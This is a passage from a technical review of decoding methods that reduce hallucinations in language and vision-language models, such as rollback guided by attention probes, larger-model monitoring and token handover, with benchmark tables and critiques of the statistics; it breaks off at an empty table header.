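*Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete system of this kind, Verifier-Guided Decoding. It removes mentions of objects that aren't in the image from image captions.

The detector reads the model's attention heads. Each head distributes a total weight of 1 over the tokens so far and draws information from them in proportion to those weights. A vision-language model also turns the image into tokens, so we can measure how much weight a head puts on the image when the model writes "dog". Heads often put their remaining weight on the first token of the input, called the attention sink.

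LLaVA-1.5-7B, the main model in the study, has 1,024 heads. For each head, Yang and colleagues record the weights on the image and on the sink, then add three measures of confidence, for a total of 2,051 numbers per object. A logistic regression converts these into a risk between 0 and 1. They trained it on about 4,000 object mentions, labelled automatically with CHAIR, which compares the objects in a caption with those annotated in the image.

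Treating the heads separately matters because the sink's weight rises in 455 heads and falls in 569 when an object is false. The average over all heads therefore has an AUROC of 0.504, barely better than guessing. The full detector reached 0.927 to 0.939 across six models, compared with 0.70 to 0.73 for the three confidence measures together. Some of the detector's success comes from simpler clues, since the type of object and its position in the caption reach 0.794 by themselves. Among mentions matched on object type and position, the detector's AUROC was 0.882.

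During generation, the system works as follows:

1. The model writes the caption with greedy decoding until a program recognises the complete name of an object. The program looks for names of several words before single words.
2. The system averages the attention measurements over the tokens of the name and calculates the risk.
3. If the risk is at or below a threshold, the model continues.
4. If the risk is higher, the system cuts the KV cache back to just before the first token of the name.
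5. It blocks the name and its synonyms.
6. The model resumes greedy decoding, and the system checks the new text in the same way, with a limit of 40 rollbacks.

Yang and colleagues set the threshold by the share of true mentions that pass it on separate images. The table shows the effect on LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions for AMBER-G, a benchmark of image descriptions. Coverage is the share of an image's objects that the caption mentions. The last two rows show REVERSE, an earlier method from *Generate, but Verify* (Wu, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) built on the same model.

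| Method | False objects, as a share of those mentioned | Coverage | Captions with a false object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 7.8% | 51.0% | 36.4% |
| Verifier-Guided Decoding, 90% of true mentions pass | 4.4% | 50.8% | 19.1% |
| Verifier-Guided Decoding, 70% of true mentions pass | 2.8% | 38.2% | 8.2% |
| REVERSE, usual threshold | 6.0% | 52.2% | 30.4% |
| REVERSE, strict threshold | 4.0% | 26.9% | 10.2% |

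With the threshold set to accept 90% of true mentions, the share of false objects fell by 43.6% and the captions kept 99.6% of their original coverage. Setting it to 98% helped little, leaving 7.5% of mentioned objects false. Setting it to 70% removed more errors but reduced coverage by a quarter.

Other models lost more coverage. At the 90% setting, Qwen2-VL-7B's share of false objects fell from 7.4% to 1.9%, but its coverage also fell, from 68.4% to 55.6%.

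Detecting false objects was again easier than correcting them. If the risk scores for true and false mentions follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.935 that passes 90% of true mentions should catch about 80% of false ones. But the share of false objects fell by only about half as much, presumably because the model often replaced one absent object with another that the detector missed.

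A poor detector can make rollback harmful. When Yang and colleagues triggered rollbacks using only the confidence measures, the share of false objects rose from 7.8% to 8.5%.

The benefit was smaller on 4,500 images from NoCaps, a different dataset for which the detector was not retrained. The share of captions that mentioned an object known to be absent fell from 8.9% to 7.9%. These captions averaged only 12 words, and the system intervened in 661 of them. Thirteen captions reached the limit of 40 rollbacks and accounted for over a third of all rollbacks, which is another reason to set a low limit. On average, a caption took 1.61 times as long to generate as with greedy decoding.

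The method doesn't transfer directly to factual questions. It measures whether the model is using evidence in its input, and a model that answers from memory has no such evidence. A similar detector might work when the prompt includes a retrieved document.

### Training a model to backtrack

REVERSE trains the model to detect its own errors. Wu and colleagues added three markers to the model's vocabulary. One opens a phrase, one closes a phrase that the image supports, and one closes a phrase that the image doesn't support. The training data contained 6.8 million questions with answers, and 2.9 million of the answers were deliberately false. The model isn't trained to predict the words inside the false phrases, so it learns to mark such phrases without learning to write them.

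At the end of each phrase, the system checks the probability of the "unsupported" marker. The usual threshold for LLaVA is only 0.003, because the model rarely gives this marker a high probability even after a false phrase. If the probability is above the threshold, the system goes back to the end of the last supported phrase and tries again. After ten failed attempts, it goes back to the last sentence boundary, and after 50 in total, it returns the answer with a warning.

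In REVERSE, Wu and colleagues raise the temperature by 0.1 with each attempt, up to 0.5 above its starting value, instead of banning the failed tokens. A phrase often starts with "a" or "the", and banning such words made the text less fluent. Verifier-Guided Decoding mostly avoids this problem by cutting at the object's name.

That increase is too small to remove a confident error. Wu and colleagues report a decoding temperature of 0, so the temperature could rise to at most 0.5. At 0.5, "Three" would return on 78% of attempts in the spread-out case and 99.98% in the confident one. REVERSE also adds a hint listing the suspect phrases to the prompt, which could shift these probabilities. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the hint raised coverage from 51.0% to 52.2% but left the share of false objects at 6.0%.

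Part of REVERSE's improvement comes from training alone, which reduced the share of false objects from 7.8% to 7.2%. Resampling reduced it further, to 6.0%. Verifier-Guided Decoding had fewer false objects than REVERSE at similar coverage, and it left the model's parameters unchanged. However, REVERSE doesn't need a list of objects and synonyms, so it can also mark other kinds of phrases, such as false descriptions of an object.

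REVERSE also made the model more cautious. On HaloQuest, a set of questions about images, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rose from 17.1% to 31.8% on questions with a false premise. It fell from 39.5% to 31.5% on visually difficult questions, because the model avoided guesses that might have been right.

### Rolling back computer code

When a model writes code, the system can run the program instead of relying on a detector. *Do Uncertainty Signals Help?* covers seven models, eight uncertainty measures and six benchmarks, one of them about security fixes. After each line the model writes, the system fills in whatever the unfinished program needs to run, then checks its syntax, runs the example tests supplied with the task and looks for repetition. It uses the results to decide whether to roll back.

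The system usually cuts at the line given in the error message. But a program can fail many lines after the mistake. If the same location fails more than twice in a row, or the message gives no usable location, the system goes back to the line with the highest uncertainty so far.

It then multiplies the weight of the failed continuation by 0.9, which is a very mild penalty. If the penalty acted directly on the probabilities in the Mars example, greedy decoding would have to fail seven times in the spread-out case and 44 times in the confident case before "It" became more probable than "Three".

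The study separated the effects of these parts using one model, CodeLlama-7B, on the 164 Python tasks in the HumanEval benchmark.

| Method | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 23% |
| Checks without rollback | 25% |
| Rollback guided by uncertainty | 27% |
| Rollback guided by error messages | 33% |
| Rollback guided by both, without the penalty | 37% |
| Rollback guided by both | 39% |

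Error messages account for most of the improvement. Adding uncertainty raised the result from 33% to 39%, about ten tasks. The researchers ran each version only once. The standard error of a difference between two independent samples of this size is about 5 points, so the gain could be due to chance. A separate run with equal token budgets showed a larger gain, from 32% to 41%.

Even if the gain is real, it doesn't show that uncertainty finds the mistake. In the separate run, the version without uncertainty rolled back 72 times per task on average, compared with 13 times for the full system. It apparently got stuck at the same lines, and a jump to any earlier line might have freed it. The study has no control that jumps to a random line. The choice of uncertainty measure also mattered little. Entropy and negative log-likelihood tended to do best, but no measure was best in every case.

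In the study's main comparison, all seven models solved more HumanEval tasks with the full system than with a baseline that restarts failed programs within the same token budget. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, solved 55% instead of 36%. The baseline was probably no better than a single attempt, which makes the comparison less informative. These runs used a temperature of 0, at which a restart should produce the same program again, and CodeLlama-7B scored 23% both with restarts and with ordinary decoding.

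Errors in code are easier to correct than factual errors because a test doesn't depend on the model's beliefs and can catch errors the model is confident about. The error message also helps locate where to cut, and a passed test is a reason to stop retrying. A false date produces no error message, so the system has to rely on a detector or search for a document. The new date may still be wrong even when the detector no longer flags an error.

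### What access each step needs

Uncertainty measures require the model's token probabilities, while probes and Verifier-Guided Decoding require its activations or attention weights. Banning a token requires control over the scores before the model picks a token, and resuming requires the ability to continue from an edited prefix. People who run an open-weight model themselves have all of this access. Paech and colleagues published versions of their sampler for two common ways to run such models, Hugging Face Transformers and servers such as vLLM.

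Commercial interfaces offer much less. The table summarises OpenAI's *Create chat completion* and Anthropic's *Create a Message* references as they stood in October and November 2026.

| Access | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Up to 20 per position, on some models | Not listed |
| Activations or attention weights | Not listed | Not listed |
| Banning a token | For a whole response, on some models | Not listed |
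| Continuing from an edited prefix | Not listed | Older models only |

OpenAI warns that newer reasoning models may not support every setting. On its developer forum, the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models" for the GPT-5 series. Where token bans work, they apply to the entire response. A user could avoid this by requesting one token at a time, but only if the interface could continue an unfinished answer.

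Anthropic used to promote that ability, which it calls prefilling. An earlier guide, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, recommended writing the start of Claude's answer and letting the model continue. According to Anthropic's page on API errors, Claude 4.6 and later models now reject such requests, as does Claude Mythos Preview. Of the models in the November reference, this leaves Claude Haiku 4.5; Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic plans to retire in January 2027; and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it scheduled for retirement on November 30, 2026. The one exception is that if a model refuses partway through an answer, another model may continue the partial text once.

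Some hosting services offer more control. The Weights & Biases chat interface, for example, has settings for both viewing token probabilities and adjusting token scores.

Only the companies that run the strongest closed models can carry out the full procedure on them. A user can paste a corrected beginning into a new message and ask the model to continue it. But the model then treats the text as part of the request rather than as its own unfinished answer, so it may rewrite the beginning or repeat the error.

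## Choosing the replacement with a larger model

Banning a failed token removes the error, but the model that made the error still chooses the replacement. A larger model usually knows more facts, so its probabilities can help find a doubtful token and choose a better one. Monitoring Decoding, the method behind the "24" example, does both with a larger model, which Chang and colleagues call the reference model.

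### Scoring a block of tokens

The small model writes three tokens at a time with greedy decoding. After each block, the reference model reads the same text and supplies its own probability for each of the three tokens. The score of a block of $m$ tokens is a weighted sum of ratios:

$$r = \sum_{s=1}^{m} w_s\,\frac{p^*(y_s)}{p(y_s)}, \qquad w_s = \frac{1}{n_s}$$

Here $p^*$ is the reference model's probability, $p$ is the small model's, and $n_s$ is the number of tokens before $y_s$. The ratio is close to 1 where the two models agree and close to 0 where the small model assigns a high probability to a token and the reference model assigns it a low one. The method can therefore catch a confident error like "24", which the small model's own probabilities don't reveal.

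The block passes if its score reaches a threshold:

$$r \ge \gamma_0 \sum_{s=1}^{m} w_s$$

The setting $\gamma_0$ lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value rejects more blocks. Suppose ten tokens come before the block and $\gamma_0$ is 0.8. The probabilities below are invented.

| Token | Weight | Small model | Reference model | Ratio | Weight × ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.100 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 1.1 | 0.110 |
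| Second | 0.091 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.009 |
| Third | 0.083 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.075 |
| Total | 0.274 | | | | 0.194 |

The method rejects the block because its score of 0.194 is below the threshold of 0.8 × 0.274, or 0.219. Rejection is correct here because the reference model assigns the second token a very low probability.

If the small model had given the first token a lower probability, 0.50, while the reference model gave it 0.95, the first ratio would rise to 1.9 and the score to 0.274. The block would then pass with the same bad second token in it.

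A bad token can lower the sum by only a limited amount, because its ratio can't fall below 0, while a good token's ratio can be far above 1. In this example, a first token with a ratio of 2.2 would put the block over the threshold whatever the other two tokens were. A ratio that high is possible when the small model gives the token a probability of 0.45 or less, which is common where several wordings would do. A false number that follows an uncertain choice of words could therefore go unnoticed.

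Capping each ratio at 1 would solve this, because both versions of the block would then score 0.184 and fail. Speculative decoding, which speeds up a large model by having it check tokens that a small model drafts, already caps each token's ratio this way. A cap isn't enough for longer blocks, though, because four tokens with a ratio of 1 and one with a ratio of 0.1 still average 0.82. Testing the lowest ratio would be safer than testing any average.

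The weights matter less than they seem to. Chang and colleagues let them shrink along the answer because early tokens influence everything that follows. But the threshold shrinks at the same rate, so the test only checks whether the weighted average of the ratios in the block is at least $\gamma_0$. In the example, the first token in the block has 20% more weight than the third, and after 100 tokens the difference is 2%. Taken literally, the formula counts only answer tokens, which would give the first token of the answer a weight of 1/0. The code presumably counts the prompt too, or starts counting from one.

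### Searching for a better block

When a block fails, Monitoring Decoding goes back to its start and builds a small tree of alternatives:

1. It takes the small model's $N$ most probable next tokens.
2. It scores each one with the same ratio and keeps the best $K$ paths.
3. It extends each of these paths with the small model's $N$ most probable next tokens, scores them, and again keeps the best $K$.
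4. When the paths are $m$ tokens long, it keeps only the best one and the small model continues from there.

Chang and colleagues used $m = 3$, $N = 2$ and $K = 2$. With these values, the search scores two candidates at the first step and four at each of the next two steps. It doesn't ban the rejected tokens, so it can return the same block.

With $N = 2$, the search considers only the small model's two top-ranked tokens, which are "Three" and "It" in the Mars example. If the reference model gives "Three" 0.05, "It" 0.50 and "Two" 0.45, the ratios for the first two are 0.08 and 1.67, so the search selects "It". Sok and colleagues found that the right first token of a name is often ranked much lower, so a search this narrow could correct many wrong names only by choosing a neutral token such as "It".

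Ranking candidates by the ratio can also favor tokens that the reference model gives a low probability, because the ratio measures only how much more probable a token is under the reference model than under the small one. Suppose the small model gives the most likely token a probability of 0.98 and the runner-up 0.005, while the reference model gives them 0.97 and 0.010. The ratio is 0.99 for the most likely token and 2.0 for the runner-up, so the runner-up ranks higher even though the reference model gives it about a hundredth of the probability it gives the most likely token.

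In the published pseudocode, the score covers only the newest token of each path, so such a runner-up could be chosen at the last step and end up in the answer. The good results suggest that this is rare or that the code scores paths differently. Ranking the candidates by the reference model's probability alone would avoid the problem.

### Accuracy

Chang and colleagues tested the method on instruction-tuned versions of Llama-2 (7 billion parameters), Llama-3 (8 billion) and Gemma-2 (2 billion). The table compares greedy decoding with Monitoring Decoding and gives the gain in percentage points. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, and NQ-Open contains questions that people typed into Google.

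| Model | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 38.2 to 44.1 (+5.9) | 64.8 to 72.1 (+7.3) | 36.6 to 40.5 (+3.9) | 24.2 to 27.5 (+3.3) |
| Llama-3 8B | 43.6 to 47.1 (+3.5) | 72.4 to 80.8 (+8.4) | 39.6 to 47.4 (+7.8) | 81.4 to 85.2 (+3.8) |
| Gemma-2 2B | 45.5 to 54.7 (+9.2) | 54.0 to 64.6 (+10.6) | 23.0 to 31.0 (+8.0) | 60.9 to 79.9 (+19.0) |

The paper's headline gains are larger because they are relative. The reported 15.4% improvement for Llama-2 on TruthfulQA is a rise of 5.9 points, from 38.2 to 44.1. The reported 34.7% improvement for Gemma-2 on NQ-Open is a rise of 8 points.

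The method reduced errors on TriviaQA by 21% to 30%, counting any correct answers it made wrong as new errors. On NQ-Open, the reduction was 6% to 13%. In Sok and colleagues' experiments, even supplying the right first token by hand fixed under half of the errors, so the method does fairly well on TriviaQA for one that isn't given the answer.

The TruthfulQA results are the least certain because they rest on 409 questions. Each score has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the 3.5-point gain for Llama-3 could be chance. With that model, the lead over the best competing method, which merges the parts that several sampled answers share, was two or three questions. The gains on TriviaQA, with 1,200 questions, are clearly larger than chance would explain.

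On GSM8K, none of the five competing methods did better than greedy decoding for any of the three models, so they are weak baselines for Monitoring Decoding. Chang and colleagues didn't include a plain majority vote over the final answers, the usual way to benefit from several samples in arithmetic.

They also varied two settings on TriviaQA, the number of candidates $N$ and $\gamma_0$. Accuracy rose markedly when $N$ went above one but improved little above six. With one candidate, the search can only return the greedy token, so the first gain just shows that searching helps. Above six, the search discards most of the extra candidates because it keeps only two paths. Setting $\gamma_0$ to zero turns the method into greedy decoding, and every higher value they tried gave better accuracy.

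Chang and colleagues' method regenerated 10% to 39% of tokens, depending on the model and benchmark. This is often more than a few, though they interpret the results as evidence that a few crucial tokens cause hallucinations. The paper gives 10.1% for TriviaQA, but its table lists that figure for Llama-3 on GSM8K, and 18% to 38% for TriviaQA. Because the search regenerates whole blocks, some regenerated tokens were only in the same block as a doubtful one, and others may have come back unchanged. The experiment doesn't show how many answers needed only one new token.

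### Where the knowledge comes from

The reference models were the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2 and Llama-3 and the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2, about 9 to 14 times as large as the models they monitored. The small model proposes the candidates and writes the rest of the answer, which shows that it can continue correctly from a better prefix. But the reference model's probabilities determine which tokens are suspect and which candidates replace them, so much of the knowledge used to correct the answer comes from the larger model.

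The gains may therefore come partly from the larger model's ability. Gemma-2's 19-point gain on GSM8K fits this explanation, since a model with 2 billion parameters has the most to gain from one with 27 billion. Chang and colleagues don't report how the reference models score alone, so readers can't tell from the table how much of their ability the method transfers.

The paper acknowledges that the method can't help with facts missing from the training data, and suggests adding an external source of knowledge. A related problem is that both models can make the same error. If the small model gives a false token a probability of 0.98 and the reference model gives it 0.80, the ratio is 0.82 and the token looks acceptable.

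Larger models can also choose the wrong token even when they give the right answer a substantial probability. Yeom and colleagues studied errors in which tokens that fit the right answer had a combined probability of at least 0.2 but a token from a different answer ranked first. In Llama base models, the wrong token's average probability in these errors was higher at 70 billion parameters (0.33) than at 1 billion (0.26).

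The two models also have to split text into the same tokens, or their probabilities don't refer to the same choices. Chang and colleagues therefore paired models from the same family. Such models tend to learn from similar data, so they are probably more likely to make the same errors.

### An earlier method: handing over names and numbers

A simpler approach is to let the second model write every token that states a fact, without first deciding whether the original token is wrong. *Collaborative decoding of critical tokens for boosting factuality of large language models* (Jin, Peng and colleagues, 2024) does this to counter a side effect of training. After a model has learned from a large body of text (pretraining), teaching it to follow instructions as a chat assistant can make it worse at recalling facts. Llama 2 70B answered 91.4% of TriviaQA questions correctly after pretraining and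 83.3% as a chat model, both with greedy decoding.

Jin and colleagues use "critical tokens" to mean names, dates, numbers and other words that state facts, correctly or not. They trained a 13-billion-parameter classifier to find these tokens. To create the training labels, they had Llama 2 70B Chat write questions and answers about Wikipedia articles and then mark the fact-stating words in its own answers. About 11% of the labels marked a token as critical.

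During generation, the chat model samples a token and the classifier predicts whether it states a fact. If it does, the system discards the token and writes the pretrained model's most probable one in its place. The discarded token never enters the chat model's context, so there is nothing to roll back. The pretrained model's prompt includes five sample questions and answers because the model hasn't learned to follow instructions.

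The table shows the share of questions whose response contained the right answer. The chat model is Llama 2 7B in every row but the last.

| Who writes the fact tokens | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model, sampling | 66.7% | 35.3% |
| Chat model, greedy decoding | 66.8% | 33.9% |
| Pretrained 7B model | 72.4% | 36.5% |
| Pretrained 13B model | 75.6% | 39.9% |
| Pretrained 70B model | 80.4% | 43.8% |
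| Pretrained 70B model writes the whole answer | 91.4% | 52.7% |

In the second row, which serves as a control, removing the randomness from the fact tokens alone didn't help, so the gains in the later rows come from the second model. With the 70B model, Jin and colleagues closed 56% of the gap to that model on TriviaQA and 49% on Natural Questions. They describe the pretrained model as the ceiling for the method because it supplies the facts. With Mistral 7B, however, the combination beat both of its component models, apparently because the sample questions suited the pretrained model badly and the chat model's text kept it on track.

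In one example, a pretrained model corrected an error made by a chat model of the same size. Asked which artist married Jane Asher in 1981, Llama 2 70B Chat answered Paul McCartney with both greedy decoding and sampling. When the pretrained model generated the name instead, the answer was Gerald Scarfe, which is correct. The pretrained model still contained the fact, but chat training had made it harder to retrieve.

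The method helped less with longer text. In biographies by the 7B models, it raised the share of supported facts from 58.0% to 63.9%, but ordinary greedy decoding with the chat model reached 63.8%. The classifier also added little over a simple rule of handing over tokens whenever entropy was high. The rule scored 71.1% on TriviaQA, compared with 72.4% for the classifier, and did slightly better than the classifier on Natural Questions. Jin and colleagues warn that the approach would be unnecessary if newer training methods stopped damaging factual recall.

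### Handing over only the tokens that change the meaning

A small model and a larger one often choose different tokens that mean the same thing, such as "let's" and "let us". Calling the larger model for these tokens wastes computation. In *R2R*, Fu, Ge and colleagues (2025) trained a system to call it only when the small model's token would change the content. Both models are reasoning models from DeepSeek's R1 family, the small one with 1.5 billion parameters and the large one with 32 billion.

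To produce training labels, they started from the large model's answers and found each position where the small model would have chosen a different token. They put the small model's token there, had the large model finish the sentence, and asked a third model, Qwen2.5-72B, whether the new sentence differed in substance from the original. If it did, they labelled the token divergent. The table gives the results for 7.6 million tokens.

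| Type of question | Small model chooses a different token | The difference changes the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 6.8% | 2.8% |
| Code | 10.3% | 4.7% |
| Question answering | 20.2% | 9.7% |
| All | 10.8% | 4.9% |

Over half of the differences were harmless. Divergence was more than three times as common in question answering as in mathematics, which suggests that results from mathematics understate how often a small model would need help with factual text.

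Fu and colleagues then trained a router, a network with 56 million parameters that estimates how likely each new token is to be divergent. It uses only the small model's output: the scores of the top 100 tokens, the chosen token and the final activations. When the estimate exceeds a threshold, the large model replaces the token with its own and the small model continues from there.

In use, the large model wrote 11% to 15% of the tokens and the small model wrote the other 85% to 89%.

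| Benchmark | Small model alone | R2R | Large model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 12% | 55% | 57% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 9% | 39% | 45% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 8% | 44% | 46% |
| Average | 10% | 46% | 50% |

R2R recovered nine tenths of the difference between the two models, perhaps partly because the small model often failed to finish. GPQA offers four choices, so guessing would score 25%, and the small model's score of 8% means many of its responses contained no usable answer. The published figures imply that its GPQA responses averaged about 28,000 tokens, close to the limit of 32,000, while R2R's averaged about 16,000. Occasional tokens from the large model seem to have kept the small one from repeating itself, which is a different benefit from correcting a wrong fact.

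When Fu and colleagues trained the router to flag harmless differences as well as divergent tokens, accuracy on AIME fell from 55% to 40%, although the large model wrote slightly more of the text. The router still calls the large model more often than the labels suggest is necessary. The large model wrote about 12% of the tokens on AIME, whereas only 2.8% of the tokens in the mathematical training data were divergent. Some of these calls are false alarms. Others may be necessary because the prefix in use is mostly the small model's own text, and the small model may go wrong more often when continuing that than when continuing the large model's text.

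The main limitation for factual correction is that "divergent" means different from the large model's answer, whether or not that answer is true. If the large model gets a fact wrong and the small one gets it right, the router learns from the labels to replace the correct token.

Switching models at single tokens also creates practical problems. *RelayGen* (2026) points out that R2R often calls the large model for just one token, while speculative decoding saves time by having the large model check many drafted tokens at once. *TokenRouter* (2026) notes that a request often reaches its next model while that model is still busy with an earlier batch.

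### Measuring disagreement directly

R2R's router has to guess where the large model would disagree. If both models run at every step, the system can measure the disagreement instead. Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, use cross-entropy, which compares the whole lists of probabilities:

$$D = -\sum_w p(w)\log_2 p^*(w)$$

In the Mars example, suppose again that the larger model gives "Three", "It" and "Two" probabilities of 0.05, 0.50 and 0.45. The disagreement is 3.01 bits when the small model spreads its probability (0.60, 0.30 and 0.10) and 4.26 bits when it is confident in "Three" (0.98, 0.01 and 0.01). Entropy missed the confident error, but cross-entropy ranks it as more serious. Any such sum over the vocabulary also gives each position its own score, so one good token can't hide a bad one as it can in Monitoring Decoding.

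Shen and colleagues paired the Qwen3-0.6B base model with Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model. When the disagreement would rank among the highest values measured on a set of calibration problems and is well above its recent average, the 8B model writes one token and the small model resumes. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Tokens that the 8B model writes | Share of tokens | Accuracy |
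|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 13.0% |
| Random positions | 25% | 26.4% |
| The start of the answer | 25% | 25.7% |
| High disagreement | about 4% | 29.1% |
| High disagreement | about 13% | 52.4% |
| All | 100% | 78.1% |

Help from the larger model on 4% of the tokens, at well-chosen positions, was more useful than help on 25% chosen at random. The Monitoring Decoding experiments lack this control, since they don't compare flagged blocks with random ones. Across 400 problems, replacement turned 152 wrong answers right and 3 right answers wrong. With Qwen3-1.7B, a larger base model, however, help on 6% of tokens lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 75.4% to 72.0%, even though it raised the average from 30.8% to 43.6%.

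Many of the new tokens contained no mathematics. Words that plan or redirect the reasoning made up 33.3% of the tokens the 8B model wrote, compared with 1.9% of the small model's text. In one example, the 8B model inserted words such as "Hmm" and "Wait", after which the small model reread an ambiguous sentence and solved the problem. These tokens work much like "It" in the "24" example, and they can't supply a missing fact either.

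*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) makes a stronger claim about a model and a version of it trained further with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Both models always took their top choice, and the experiment replaced the original model's token wherever the trained model would have chosen differently. This produced the trained model's own answer, so the accuracy necessarily matched the trained model's exactly. The informative findings are that only 1% to 4% of tokens had to be replaced and that replacing tokens only where the original model had high entropy worked about as well. Random substitutions gave no improvement.

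### Whether the small model can use the token

In all of these handover methods, the replacement is the larger model's top choice. That choice may not suit the small model, which has to write what comes next. For example, a large model might skip a step in a calculation and leave the small one unable to continue.

*Select to Think* (Ye, Zhang et al., 2026) restricts the larger model to choosing among tokens that the small one proposes. Where the two models disagreed strongly, the preferred token of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was among the top eight of a 1.5-billion-parameter one 95% of the time. This supports Monitoring Decoding's approach of searching the small model's candidates, though with eight of them instead of two. The 95% figure comes from reasoning, where the choice is often between a few ways to continue, so it probably doesn't hold for names the small model can't recall.

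In *FutureBridge*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have both models propose eight tokens and train a separate ranker to choose the one that the small model can best build on. To score each candidate for training, they place it before a continuation by the large model that ends in a correct answer, and measure the probability the small model assigns to the next 64 tokens. The ranker learns to predict these scores from the candidate and the text before it, so it doesn't need the continuation during generation.

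One experiment tested Qwen3-1.7B with help from Qwen3-32B on five mathematics benchmarks. The system called the larger model only when entropy was in roughly the top 1%, an average of 4.8 times per problem, and inserted one token each time.

| Who proposes the tokens | How the system chooses | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | Greedy decoding, no help | 37.3% |
| Both models | Large model's probability | 47.2% |
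| Small model | Large model's probability | 49.1% |
| Small model | FutureBridge's ranker | 47.9% |
| Both models | FutureBridge's ranker | 50.4% |

The second row effectively uses the large model's top choice. This gives most of the improvement, a gain of 9.9 points from about five tokens per problem. Limiting the large model to tokens the small model proposed added another 1.9 points, which supports the idea that the large model's top choice is sometimes a poor fit.

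The evidence for the new ranker is weaker. It did better than the large model's probabilities when both models proposed tokens, but worse when only the small model did. Li and colleagues report that letting the 32B model write the rest of the solution from the first request for help gave only 48.4%. It would be surprising if five single tokens from a model helped more than letting it finish the solution. Li and colleagues cut off every answer at 4,096 tokens, which may have lowered the larger model's score if its reasoning is longer.

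Another way to handle unsuitable tokens is to adjust the larger model's choice. *Token-Level LLM Collaboration via FusionRoute* (2026) selects a specialist model for each token, then adds corrections to the specialist's scores before choosing the token, because even a strong specialist fails on some tokens.

### When one token is too little

Replacing a single token can correct an answer only if the small model can complete the rest correctly. Trivedi, Surineni and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Triggered Sparse Collaborative Decoding*, tested longer contributions by letting GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini add a short passage to a small model's solution whenever a predictor flagged the solution as likely to fail. The method needs only text from the larger model, so it works with a commercial model that doesn't expose its token probabilities.

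Llama-3.2-1B alone solved about 48% of a sample of GSM8K problems. The table shows the best result at each passage length, with repaired and spoiled answers as shares of all problems.

| Tokens per passage | Accuracy | Repaired | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 50.5% | 11.8% | 9.0% |
| 32 | 77.8% | 33.2% | 3.2% |
| 64 | 85.0% | 40.0% | 2.8% |
| 96 | 88.8% | 42.5% | 1.5% |

Eight tokens from the larger model spoiled almost as many answers as they repaired. With 96, the larger model wrote an average of 195 tokens per problem, enough for a complete solution to many grade-school problems, so it was doing much of the solving itself. Each figure is also slightly optimistic, because Trivedi and colleagues chose the best of several trigger thresholds on the same 200 problems.

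This method adds the passage after the existing text and deletes nothing, which may explain why its results seem to contradict the gains from single tokens. If the small model has already made a mistake, the larger one has to correct it within the passage, and eight tokens are rarely enough for that. Replacing a token before the mistake enters the prefix avoids this problem.

Trivedi and colleagues also found that the uncertainty of a single token barely predicts whether the final answer will be wrong (AUROC 0.47 to 0.53). A predictor that used the pattern of uncertainty over the whole solution reached 0.86, but only 0.60 from the first 16 tokens alone. The system can therefore intervene early on weak evidence or wait until the solution is harder to redirect. Fu and colleagues found uncertainty more useful, with entropy averaging 3.8 times as high at divergent tokens as at others. However,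 they were predicting whether a token changes the sentence, which is easier than predicting whether the final answer will be wrong.

A larger model may need to write only a short passage to supply a factual answer. If it can produce a name that the smaller model can't, it should write the whole name before the smaller model resumes, because the first token alone often isn't enough for the smaller model to complete it correctly.

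## Choosing the replacement without a larger model

A larger model isn't always available, and the model that made the error may already encode the correct fact. Several methods therefore use signals from the model itself to choose the replacement. Most use its activations, and one tests whether the answer changes when the question is reworded.

### Checking a token just after the model writes it

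*DSVD* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes Dynamic Self-Verify Decoding, which combines a probe with a short rollback. To get training labels, Guo and colleagues had each model answer questions from EntityQuestions, a set of short factual questions with known answers. They labelled every token of a correct answer as safe. In each wrong answer, they found the position where the model had given the correct answer its highest probability, and labelled the token the model wrote there as the error.

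In "Fullers Bridge is located in New Zealand", for example, that position would probably be right after "in", where the model should have written "Australia", so the token "New" would get the error label. The probe has a small network at every layer and averages the networks' outputs into a risk $z$ between 0 and 1.

During generation, the system works as follows:

1. The model writes with greedy decoding while the probe scores each token.
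2. If any of the last ten tokens has a risk above 0.5, the system goes back ten tokens.
3. Beam search produces five continuations of 20 tokens each.
4. The system keeps the continuation with the best score and resumes greedy decoding after it.

The score combines the model's own probabilities with the probe's risk:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i \left[\log p(y_i) - 0.1 \log z_i\right]$$

The second term favours low-risk continuations. Going back ten tokens allows for errors that become clear only in later text. For example, "located in New" could still continue correctly as "New South Wales", because the bridge is in Sydney. Guo and colleagues also found that the probe tended to flag a position slightly after the true error.

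The risk term is weak. Having ten times the risk of another continuation at a single token lowers a continuation's probability by a factor of only $10^{0.1}$, or 1.26. A tenfold difference at all 20 tokens gives a factor of 100, which is barely enough for "It" at 0.01 to beat "Three" at 0.98. The better continuation also has to be among the five that beam search returns. The system doesn't ban the deleted text, and the published algorithm empties the list of recent risks after a rollback, so nothing triggers a second rollback if the new text is also false.

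The table compares greedy decoding with Dynamic Self-Verify Decoding. The TruthfulQA score is the share of true answers multiplied by the share of informative ones. StrategyQA contains yes-or-no questions that require several facts, and SciQ contains science exam questions. FActScore is the share of individual facts in generated biographies that a reference source supports.

| Model | TruthfulQA | StrategyQA | SciQ | EntityQuestions | FActScore |
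|---|---|---|---|---|---|
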